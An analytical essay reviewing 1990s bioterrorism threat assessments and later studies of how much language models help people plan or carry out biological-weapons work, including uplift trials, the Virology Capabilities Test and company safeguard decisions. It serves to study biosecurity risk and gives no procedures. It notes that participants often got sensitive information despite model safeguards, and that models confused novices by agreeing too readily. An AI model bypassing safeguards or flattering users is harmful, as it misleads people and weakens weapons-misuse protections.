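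### How well does the 1988 framework fit?

Kasperson and colleagues' framework, published a decade earlier, explains much of this. Officials treated Tokyo as a sign of things to come, and its 12 deaths alarmed them more about future weapons than the 168 in Oklahoma City did, as the framework would predict. Cohen's bag of sugar shows the power of a symbol. Lederberg's Nobel Prize lent weight to his judgements about terrorists, a subject outside his field. The response also had ripple effects of the kind the framework describes, because part of the new money funded organisations that would repeat the warning. One was a centre at Johns Hopkins University, whose first conference drew almost a thousand people to hear speakers and follow fictional epidemics spreading through American cities.

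The framework is less helpful in explaining why the warning caught on when it did. Lederberg had given much the same warning in 1990 and 1993, to little effect. The Tokyo sarin attack is the obvious explanation for the change, but the framework could have accommodated either outcome, a weakness critics have noted in other cases. The framework also assumes that messages pass from one station to the next, while in Washington a few people occupied several stations at once. Young ran the 1993 exercise, testified to the Senate, advised the novelist, moderated the roundtable and drafted its report. Clinton might have taken these for separate sources that agreed.

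Kasperson and colleagues expected public disputes between experts to increase alarm. Experts did disagree about bioterrorism, but mostly at specialist conferences, in audit reports and in closed meetings, and the major news media rarely covered the dispute. The public saw a near-consensus, which was probably more alarming than an open argument would have been.

The order of events is the hardest part to fit into the framework's account of society's response, in which people interpret what they have heard and political groups then take up the issue. Wright found no sign that the American press or public in 1995 saw the Tokyo attack as the start of a trend. The *New York Times* was more concerned about what Clinton's counterterrorism bill would do to civil liberties. By then the president was already talking about the danger constantly, and Clarke had made it a top priority on paper. The wave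 of frightening articles, broadcasts and novels came in late 1997 and 1998. The framework allows for a president as an early amplifier, since it counts public agencies among the stations. But anyone who used it to look for the beginnings of this scare in newspaper coverage or public opinion would have dated them about two years too late.

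## How accurate were the 1990s bioterror threat assessments?

Officials who warned about bioterrorism in the 1990s claimed that an attack could kill an enormous number of people and that one was coming. The claim about damage held up fairly well when stated with its conditions. The claim about likelihood had much less evidence behind it, and most of what has happened since has counted against it. The exception is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

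### How much damage?

The sceptics and those issuing the warnings disagreed less about how much damage a biological attack could do than their tone suggested. Jonathan Tucker, a sceptic and weapons specialist at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, accepted in *Toxic Terror* (2000) that a well-executed release over a crowded city could infect thousands of people at once. Milton Leitenberg, who had told the Senate how badly Aum Shinrikyo's biological work went, became the most persistent critic of the warnings, but he also wrote that a biological attack by terrorists, though of "extremely low probability", might "produce high mortality". Alan Pearson quotes this passage in *Bioweapons*, a 2005 review of Leitenberg's work in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

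The sceptics doubted that terrorists could meet the conditions assumed in estimates such as the 1993 figure of one to three million deaths in Washington, and no terrorist has come close.

The officials who had to equip hospitals used a much smaller number. *Combating Terrorism* (1999), a study by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, reports that the health department planned its city medical teams around 1,000 casualties, including the injured. The department admitted the figure was arbitrary, and no federal agency the auditors asked had a working definition of "mass casualties".

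### Vulnerability in place of threat

Tucker mainly complained that officials and journalists had focused on the vulnerability of large cities and neglected the threat. A modern city's vulnerability is potentially unlimited, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend. However much Congress spent on defenses, an analyst could always describe an attack that would get past them.

John Parachini, Tucker's colleague at Monterey, made the same point at a House hearing on 20 October 1999, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism* (2000). He thought people were overstating the threat, and he traced the worst-case scenarios to experts on state weapons programmes. Their knowledge was relevant, he said, but covered only part of the problem. Clinton's 1998 roundtable had the same gap, since it included no specialist in terrorist groups.

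Leitenberg blames the exaggeration of the threat on the word "bioterrorism." In an argument quoted in Bain and Cirincione (2006), *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, he says the word came to mean any use of biological weapons, whether by a state or by anyone else, which made it easy to credit terrorists with the abilities of states. The 1997 medical article did this when it took the Washington casualty estimate, which was about states, and applied it to terrorists. Leitenberg also calls the exaggeration deliberate, which is harder to accept. Clinton and Clarke seem to have believed their warnings, and they would have given much the same speeches if they had honestly misunderstood what a casualty estimate means.

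Warnings that a bioterror attack would be terrible easily turned into predictions that one would happen. To sum up the mood in Washington, *The Great Superterrorism Scare* (Sprinzak, 1998) quotes Defense Secretary Cohen: "The question is no longer if this will happen, but when." Brian Jenkins of RAND told the House hearing that people had been writing about terrorists with germs for decades. The belief that an attack was only a matter of time was newer, and had become, he said, "kind of a new orthodoxy".

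The chairman, Christopher Shays, had given an example earlier that morning, when he said that he and several colleagues no longer saw such an attack as a question of "if". He had also asked Henry Hinton, who was presenting the auditors' findings, whether a nuclear, biological or chemical attack would happen in the United States within 20 years. Hinton answered that, according to the intelligence agencies, an attempt was becoming more likely. When Shays repeated this a few minutes later, he described it as something the country would "have to deal" with. Hinton promptly corrected him, saying that the key word was "attempt" and that he had not studied nuclear weapons at all.

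### What the auditors asked for

GAO's auditors examined how hard it would be for terrorists without a state's help to cause at least 1,000 casualties, and whether the government had worked out how likely that was. Experts told them that some chemical attacks would be fairly easy, but that a biological attack on this scale would present "extraordinary" technical and operational challenges.

GAO found that the intelligence agencies had written formal estimates of the threat from foreign terrorists, but the FBI had never put its views on domestic terrorists into a formal assessment. Nobody had combined the two into a national risk assessment that ranked possible attacks by both likelihood and severity. GAO recommended that the attorney general direct the FBI to write the domestic threat assessment and sponsor the national risk assessment.

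The gap affected the health department's plans for a national stockpile of drugs and vaccines. Several items on its list did not match the agents that intelligence agencies thought terrorists were more likely to use. The ad hoc group of health and medical officials behind the list had apparently started from the worst consequences they could imagine, without a set method or a record of their reasoning.

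The rise in the FBI's caseload in the late 1990s was poor evidence that more people were trying to make biological weapons. The bureau opened 22 investigations involving biological materials in 1997 and 112 in 1998, but most of its investigations into weapons of mass destruction in those years concerned threats or hoaxes. Tucker suspected that sensational coverage had inspired them.

The Pentagon, the CIA and the Justice Department agreed that the country needed a national risk assessment, although the CIA asked that its director not sponsor it. The health department objected that GAO had underestimated the threat and relied on experience from war zones. GAO replied that the weapons experts it had consulted knew how to cause mass casualties, whether civilian or military.

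Raymond Zilinskas, another Monterey scientist, raised a more basic objection, telling the House Committee on Government Reform that nobody could carry out the assessment GAO wanted. He had once tried to apply a federal method to the release of genetically engineered marine organisms, but found that the necessary information did not exist. He thought terrorists would be harder still to assess, because an assessor would have to know each group's skills and what its members were thinking. He preferred to start with natural disease outbreaks, which he considered the largest biological threat.

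He was probably right that nobody could have produced a reliable probability. But GAO wanted a ranking, which is easier to produce. Jenkins offered a rough one at the same hearing, saying that hoaxes would continue, that limited attacks were more likely than large ones, and that crude releases in enclosed places were more likely than the poisoning of a city. That ranking has held up well for more than 25 years.

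The fault persisted after the 1990s. On 17 October 2001, with the anthrax letters already in the news, GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2001) again recommended a threat assessment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) described the Department of Homeland Security's assessments as a big computational advance that still relied on vulnerabilities and severe consequences. Because the assessments took little account of what actual enemies wanted or could do, they could not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other dangers.

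### The sceptics and their opponents

Ehud Sprinzak, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, based his argument on terrorists' motives. He split the official view into two claims: that anyone with a college science education could make a devastating weapon, and that the world was full of fanatics eager to use one. He accepted the first as "largely valid", at least for the few who could solve the problems of production and dispersal, but called the second "utterly false". He argued that most terrorists have political aims, want public sympathy and hope to survive. They also become violent gradually and make their views known as they do, so a competent police force can find them. His exceptions were apocalyptic cults, groups seeking revenge for a genocide, and small deranged cells, though the cells would probably lack the skill.

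To gather evidence on both motive and capability, Tucker commissioned twelve case studies of groups and individuals said to have sought chemical or biological weapons between 1945 and 1998. The researchers used court documents, declassified files and interviews, including some with the former terrorists. Several of the most frequently cited cases turned out to be apocryphal. None of the hundreds of incidents in the wider record caused mass casualties. Tucker conceded that twelve cases are not a statistical sample, and that an attack that harmed nobody might have gone unnoticed.

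Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, put more weight on capability. He surveyed the twentieth century and found only a handful of private groups that had prepared a pathogen or tried to. By one count, chemical and biological terrorism together had killed one person in the United States in a hundred years. He pointed out that influenza killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year.

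The case for concern was stronger than Cohen's bag of sugar would suggest. *America's Achilles' Heel* (1998), by Richard Falkenrath, Robert Newman and Bradley Thayer, made the most careful version of it. The book argued that an attack was unlikely but would be disastrous, and that the likelihood was rising as more groups became able to acquire such weapons and more became willing to kill on a large scale. The historian Walter Laqueur made a similar argument. Tucker replied that it was not yet clear whether the groups able to acquire the weapons were also the ones willing to kill on that scale.

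Shays argued that if officials ranked threats by what terrorists had usually done, they would underrate an improbable attack with terrible consequences. To use invented numbers, if an attack that would kill a million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, it averages 1,000 deaths a year, enough to justify serious spending, but if the chance is one in a million, the average is one death a year. The right level of spending depends on that probability, which nobody knew, and Shays himself admitted that he could think of a lot of very large consequences.

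Lederberg's best argument was that the government had not planned for an attack, which mattered whatever the odds of one. Others assumed the danger was everywhere. The New York Review of Books criticised a 1998 article by three former officials, Ashton Carter, John Deutch and Philip Zelikow, for dramatising the threat. The article called for elaborate defences against attacks from anywhere at any time.

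By 2005, Tara O'Toole, who headed the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh, was calling bioterrorism "one of the most pressing problems we have on the planet today". Leitenberg answered, "No. Absolutely not." The strongest argument for O'Toole's view was that biology was advancing so quickly that terrorists' past failures were a poor guide to their future abilities.

Pearson, in Issues in Science and Technology, found weaknesses in the arguments of both Leitenberg and his critics. The critics dismissed the past as a guide, yet relied on Aum Shinrikyo and old state programmes for their own scenarios. Pearson wrote that most public assessments in effect assumed an attack was certain over some unspecified period. But Leitenberg had few cases from which to judge a trend, and he dealt too briefly with the progress of biology, mainly by remarking that experts had been citing it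 for nearly 20 years. Pearson thought the chance of a significant attack was low, though perhaps higher than Leitenberg believed. This seems a fair judgement of the evidence at the time, since the experts' earlier predictions could have been premature rather than wrong.

### The groups that tried

Aum Shinrikyo had almost every advantage a private group could have, including tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars, scientists from good universities, and police who left it alone for years. It attempted ten biological attacks between 1990 and 1995 by Tucker's count, or six by Sprinzak's, and all of them failed. Some of its members reportedly infected themselves. Its sarin attacks, however, killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 12 in Tokyo the next year.

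Both camps cite Aum Shinrikyo. The cult proved that a group could want to commit mass murder and prepare for it without the authorities intervening, and Tucker thought its Tokyo attack could have killed thousands if the cult had carried it out better. But its experience is evidence against the claim that biological weapons were easy to make.

Al-Qaida was a harder case for the sceptics to explain because it had political aims and still killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. The old rule that terrorists want a large audience and few deaths clearly did not apply to every group. Al-Qaida also wanted biological weapons. Leitenberg reconstructed its efforts from papers that American forces found in Afghanistan. A Pakistani microbiologist had collected scientific literature and advised on equipment, and a Malaysian with a biology degree was to do the laboratory work, but according to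 Leitenberg they never obtained a dangerous strain. Sprinzak had accepted the claim that terrorists had the capability and rejected the claim that they had the motive, but the reverse was true of al-Qaida.

In March 2005, a presidential commission concluded that al-Qaida's programme had been more advanced than analysts had believed before the war in Afghanistan, and cited reports that the group had grown one agent. But the commission also acknowledged doubts about whether these reports were reliable, and Leitenberg suspected that they added little to the papers he had already seen.

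The CIA's public account of bin Laden's biological weapons work grew stronger between 2002 and 2003. In February 2002, its director, George Tenet, told senators that bin Laden was "pursuing a sophisticated biological weapons research program". In 2003, he said he had told them that bin Laden "has a sophisticated biological weapons capability". Tenet thus presented the stronger claim, that bin Laden already had a capability, as his earlier testimony.

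In 2003, police and journalists reported traces of the poison ricin in a London flat. Government scientists had established that there was none, but a colleague who misunderstood or confused their results had told the police that ricin was present. Two years later, a United Nations group was still reporting that militants in Britain had come close to an attack with unconventional weapons.

Peter Bergen, a terrorism analyst, reviews the later record in CTC Sentinel (2026). Al-Qaida's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who led the hunt for the bombers recalled that the victims were killed by the blasts, not the chlorine. Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but it made only weak mustard gas. In January 2005, Senator Bill Frist, then the majority leader, predicted that an "inevitable"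 biological attack would come within ten years. Nothing resembling the catastrophe he feared had happened by January 2015.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax reached journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America", but the FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US government's own biodefence programme, was solely responsible. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested that conclusion.

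The 2001 anthrax letters gave reasonable support to people who had warned of bioterrorism, and showed that anyone who had called such an attack impossible was wrong. The letters killed Americans less than three years after Clinton called an attempt "highly likely". The material was of high quality, and Leitenberg accepted that the sender could have used it to do much more harm.

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, he already had what Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida had failed to assemble: a lethal strain, a proper laboratory and years of relevant experience. Leitenberg, writing before the FBI had named Ivins, called the letters "the sole outlier event" and argued that their meaning depended on who had sent them. An attack by Ivins would show that the obstacles to bioterrorism do little to stop someone who already has these things, but not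 that outsiders such as al-Qaida could overcome them.

The auditors' study covered only terrorists working without access to state laboratories. Hinton told the House Committee on Government Reform that they had not considered a rogue scientist from a state programme. Rod Blagojevich, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether leaving out possibilities such as a Russian scientist paid by Iran undercut the conclusion that others had overstated the threat. Hinton thought the conclusion stood, and it did hold for outsiders. But the attack two years later apparently came from an insider at an American laboratory, a case the study had excluded.

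The death toll was also far below what officials had prepared for. Sprinzak came closer than most in 1998, when he wrote that the real danger was widespread panic after a small incident with a few dozen deaths. But he expected warning signs from radical groups, so he did not foresee an attacker like Ivins.

### Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm

By then, warnings also drew on elaborate exercises, including two that O'Toole helped design. In Dark Winter (June 2001), former officials played a National Security Council responding to a smallpox attack on the United States. In Atlantic Storm (January 2005), former leaders from several countries responded to a similar attack on both sides of the Atlantic.

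Such an exercise is a vulnerability assessment, because it begins after the attack has succeeded. The designers still have to choose their assumptions, and Leitenberg thought they had chosen badly. Bain and Cirincione report that each infected person in Dark Winter passed smallpox to ten others, compared with a historical average of three. Starting from one case, the third round of transmission produces 1,000 new cases at a rate of ten and 27 at a rate of three.

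The designers replied that they had taken their figure from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 that began when travellers brought the disease in, and had relied on the ones most like their scenario. This is a reasonable answer for the first round of infections, when doctors do not yet recognise the disease and few people are immune, because an average over many outbreaks would include those that doctors caught early. But a rate of ten is much harder to defend for later rounds, once people know about the epidemic and start to avoid one another.

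Leitenberg accused the designers of Atlantic Storm of "grossly misleading assumptions" about how easily terrorists could make and spread the smallpox. He said neither the American nor the Soviet programme had ever achieved the form used in the exercise. People who run exercises usually answer that they are testing decisions, not predicting attacks. That is a good defence of the exercise, but it doesn't justify citing the exercise as evidence that an attack is likely.

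### Why information was not enough

Shays told the 1999 hearing that a Princeton student had designed a nuclear weapon using material from libraries, and that people could now find directions for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by turning on a computer. Hinton agreed that hundreds of thousands of people might have relevant technical skills. But he said the skills needed to turn an agent into a weapon were much less common. Experts had told his team that, for biological weapons, probably only veterans of state programmes had them.

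Later research helps to explain why. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who have studied the history of state weapons programmes, emphasise tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practising and by working beside someone who already has it. Much of it is never written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that teams as well as individuals hold this knowledge, so secrecy, bad management and the loss of key people can all destroy it.

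Other cases fit this account. Iraq had the resources of a state, yet Leitenberg reports that it failed to produce a chemical weapon between 1971 and 1978 and that its biological programme failed twice in the same decade. Al-Qaida had textbooks, journal articles and an adviser with a doctorate, but the adviser would not do the laboratory work himself. Bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in April 1999 that finding a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" forward. (In the same memo he remarked that al-Qaida had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.)

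One weakness of the theory is that an analyst can blame almost any failure on missing tacit knowledge in hindsight. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida also lacked a suitable strain, and American forces cut al-Qaida's work short. Some tacit knowledge also stops being tacit over time, because people write it down or build it into equipment.

AI could change only part of this explanation. Groups that failed already had plenty of written information, so a system that only finds and summarises papers would not remove their main obstacle. Advice alone cannot provide a dangerous strain, a laboratory, practical skill or a team that can keep a secret. But AI might replace some of what Zawahiri wanted from a specialist, which was the ability to look at a failed attempt, work out what probably went wrong and suggest what to try next. Experts can put this part of their experience into words, even if nobody has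 published it in one place.

CTC Sentinel reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned in June 2026 that some AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. If so, AI now has the part of the expertise that a specialist can explain, but carrying out the procedures is a separate skill. Aum Shinrikyo's trained scientists could presumably have answered many such questions too, yet their biological weapons did not work.

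## What does the evidence say about AI and weapons?

A biological attack requires knowledge, a workable plan, successful laboratory work and a way to release the agent. Researchers have tested how much AI helps with the first three, but they cannot ethically test a release. Much of the disagreement about AI and weapons is over how well success in one of these areas predicts success in the others.

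Most of the studies concern large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some test a model on its own, and others measure how much a model helps people compared with using the internet alone.

### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

The earliest well-known study had no comparison group. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, Emily Soice and colleagues had three groups of three or four students, none with scientific training, use chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers wrote that their findings suggested chatbots would "make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to people with almost no laboratory experience. But as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues pointed out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), nobody checked what similar students could have found with a search engine. The exercise showed that chatbots would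 supply relevant information, but not that they made a difference, and it did not test whether the students could do any laboratory work.

In 2024, researchers at RAND randomly gave teams either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, then scored the teams' attack plans. The 45 participants varied in their knowledge of biology and of chatbots. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the chatbots had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. But with only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its chatbots dated from the summer of 2023.

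OpenAI ran a larger trial in early 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those with only the internet, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the other students. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI also noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Gupta and colleagues describe the evaluation as having no control group, but the participants with only the internet served as one. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model in the same year, but published too little detail for outsiders to judge the result. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies, so they were not fully independent of one another.

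Peppin and colleagues, who came from universities, a research institute and two AI companies, reviewed this work at the end of 2024. They found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. They criticised the studies' narrow focus on information, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical training. By some estimates, only about 30,000people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain from an idea to a release.

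Peppin and colleagues were right that the studies were weak, but they also wrote that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, which a few small trials could not establish. They did not rule out that better models would increase the risk, and the models improved quickly.

### Answering questions

Early biology tests for AI were mostly multiple-choice quizzes, and by 2023 the leading models were getting near-perfect scores on some of them, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). In spring 2025, SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, introduced a much harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 279 questions about practical problems in the virology laboratory, such as why an experiment has failed, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

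Expert virologists scored about 22%, even though they could use the internet and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The score is low partly because each question lists four to ten statements, and the virologists had to select every true statement and no false ones to get the mark. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3% of the time.

OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists tested, even on questions chosen to suit each expert's specialism. This is the best-known result in the field, but it is easy to misread. The 94% is the share of experts o3 beat, not the share of questions it answered correctly. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the result initially shocked his team because the questions seemed to require hands-on experience. He came to suspect that people call such knowledge tacit partly because they need years of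 practice to connect and remember so many scattered facts.

The test still measures a model's knowledge of virology, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes from the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The Beam evaluation used only the 107 questions without images, so its score cannot be compared with scores on the whole test.

Even when a model can answer a question correctly, a beginner using it may not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most did a single computing task, either with AI or without. The models dated from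 2025.

On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, beating the experts' score. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. The comparison with experts is less controlled than the one between novices with and without AI, because the experts worked under their own time limits. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the results depend heavily on who they were.

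Two of the study's headline results sound stronger than they are. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the body of the paper, 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That share may include people who had difficulty but didn't mention it, yet the abstract reports that all 89.6% described little difficulty.

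Government testers found the same general pattern. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. By then, every leading model it tested was better than human experts at answering questions about failed experiments. The best model scored a little over 80%, compared with the experts' 44%. Other AI models marked the answers, and the institute acknowledges that checking their marking is still a problem. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts for the first time on questions that included photographs of laboratory work, of the kind a confused beginner might send.

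### Why two companies strengthened their safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the company's policy, a model needs these protections if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using such weapons.

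Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. It said it had decided to protect its next model before determining whether the protections were necessary, because it wanted them ready before they were required and expected to need practice refining them. The company later called the decision precautionary and linked it to its models' rising evaluation scores. Its own trials with novices also contributed. According to Zhang and colleagues, they showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, though such trials had only about eight to ten participants.

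OpenAI made a similar decision later in 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web. Its *ChatGPT agent* report says the company treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

Both companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out that their models might help novices make weapons. This is a sensible safety policy, since by the time a company had proof, some novices might already have used its model that way. But the decisions are weak evidence about what the models could do. A sentence such as "OpenAI rated its model a high biological risk" is accurate but misleading, because it omits the company's admission that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices this help.

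The companies sounded more worried over the following months. In December 2025, OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, Anthropic kept its Opus 4.6 model at the same safety level as Opus 4, but admitted that it was unsure how uplift in a test would translate to the real world. It also said it had a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack and what they would need, partly because governments restrict the relevant information. Anthropic lacked a threat assessment, as the auditors had found the US government did in 1999.

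### Writing a plan

People who can answer isolated questions may still be unable to put the answers together. The UK institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is strong evidence of an effect, but its practical size depends on how many people succeed without AI. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a success rate of 5% to about 20%, and a rate of 20% to about 54%.

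A feasible protocol describes only one of the many procedures a weapon requires. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, divided 527 participants among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios and tested their plans for whole attacks. Participants in the first three groups had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some participants wrote a plan with an unreleased AI model, some with only a search engine, and some with a search engine on the first day and the model on the second. Specialists graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

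The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. AI improved some non-scientific parts of the chemical plans when people used it for revision, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon added safeguards against the radiological uplift, repeated the test, and reported that the model no longer provided material uplift.

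This is one of the largest studies of its kind, and it counts against the idea that any good chatbot turns a biology student into a competent planner of attacks. AI may still have improved the biological plans slightly, because a small improvement would have failed the test. The study also covers only one company's model. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are only the specialists' opinions, and no one can check them against real outcomes. On the specialists' lowest average estimate, the biological plans written with AI had a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties.

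People with expertise may gain more than novices. In a 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctoral-level training earned 64% of the available marks for their plans with AI and 37% with the internet alone, a significant difference. The assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. Transformer reported that in earlier exercises at Google and Anthropic, models generally helped experts work faster but tended to confuse novices, for instance by agreeing with them too readily.

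### Working in a laboratory

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience did a basic genetic engineering exercise with either AI or only the internet. The pilot found no significant difference, but a trial that size is mainly useful for learning how to run a larger one.

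The main evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology teaching. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

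The researchers chose tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome, and hardly anyone completed them all.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
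|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and expert forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with AI had a very slightly lower completion rate than the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76). The trial's designers and the people who forecast its result had all expected AI to more than double the rate.

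The trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* appropriately claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

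Other measurements from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. More people with AI reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they registered in advance.

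Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Researchers had expected the cell task to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from an experienced colleague, but more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it.

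### Was the problem the hands or the advice?

Many people took the trial as proof that a lack of practical skill is what stops novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged this reading in November 2026 in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and their colleague Jon Sanders reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which can be done entirely on a computer.

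The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which seemed to show that most had failed at the manual lab work. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a workable method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual work was about 41%, rather than 21%.

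The models had often given bad advice, which would help explain why DNA assembly was the only one of the five tasks in which the group with AI did worse than the other group. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and are better at handling badly worded questions.

If better advice had led all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials to a correct design, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right design may also have been the most skilled at lab work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but measuring how much would require a new trial.

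The UK institute's 2025 report hinted at a more positive result. It mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no figures for these studies and mentions no comparison group, and the heavy users may simply have been the most determined people. In the cell task at Active Site, people who used AI more did not do better.

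### Why a result at one stage does not settle the next

Experts write most test questions, and they know which details matter. A beginner in the lab may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe it so badly that the model solves a different problem. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the gap between the models' test scores and the study participants' results. Beginners also struggle to recognise wrong answers that a trained biologist would often catch.

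An attack also depends on several stages all succeeding. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan, a 10% chance of making the laboratory work succeed, and a 5% chance of carrying out the release. If the stages are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. An AI system that raises the chance of a sound plan to 80% raises the overall chance to 0.4%. It would then be accurate to report either that AI has quadrupled the danger or that the attack would still fail more than 99% of the time. If AI also raised the chance of laboratory success to 40%, the overall chance would be 1.6%. A study of planning alone can measure the improvement in planning but not the improvement in laboratory work.

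Most novices failed in one laboratory, but that does not mean that a trained biologist would fail, or that novices with more time would. Active Site's participants had eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help. But they had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would first have to obtain, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

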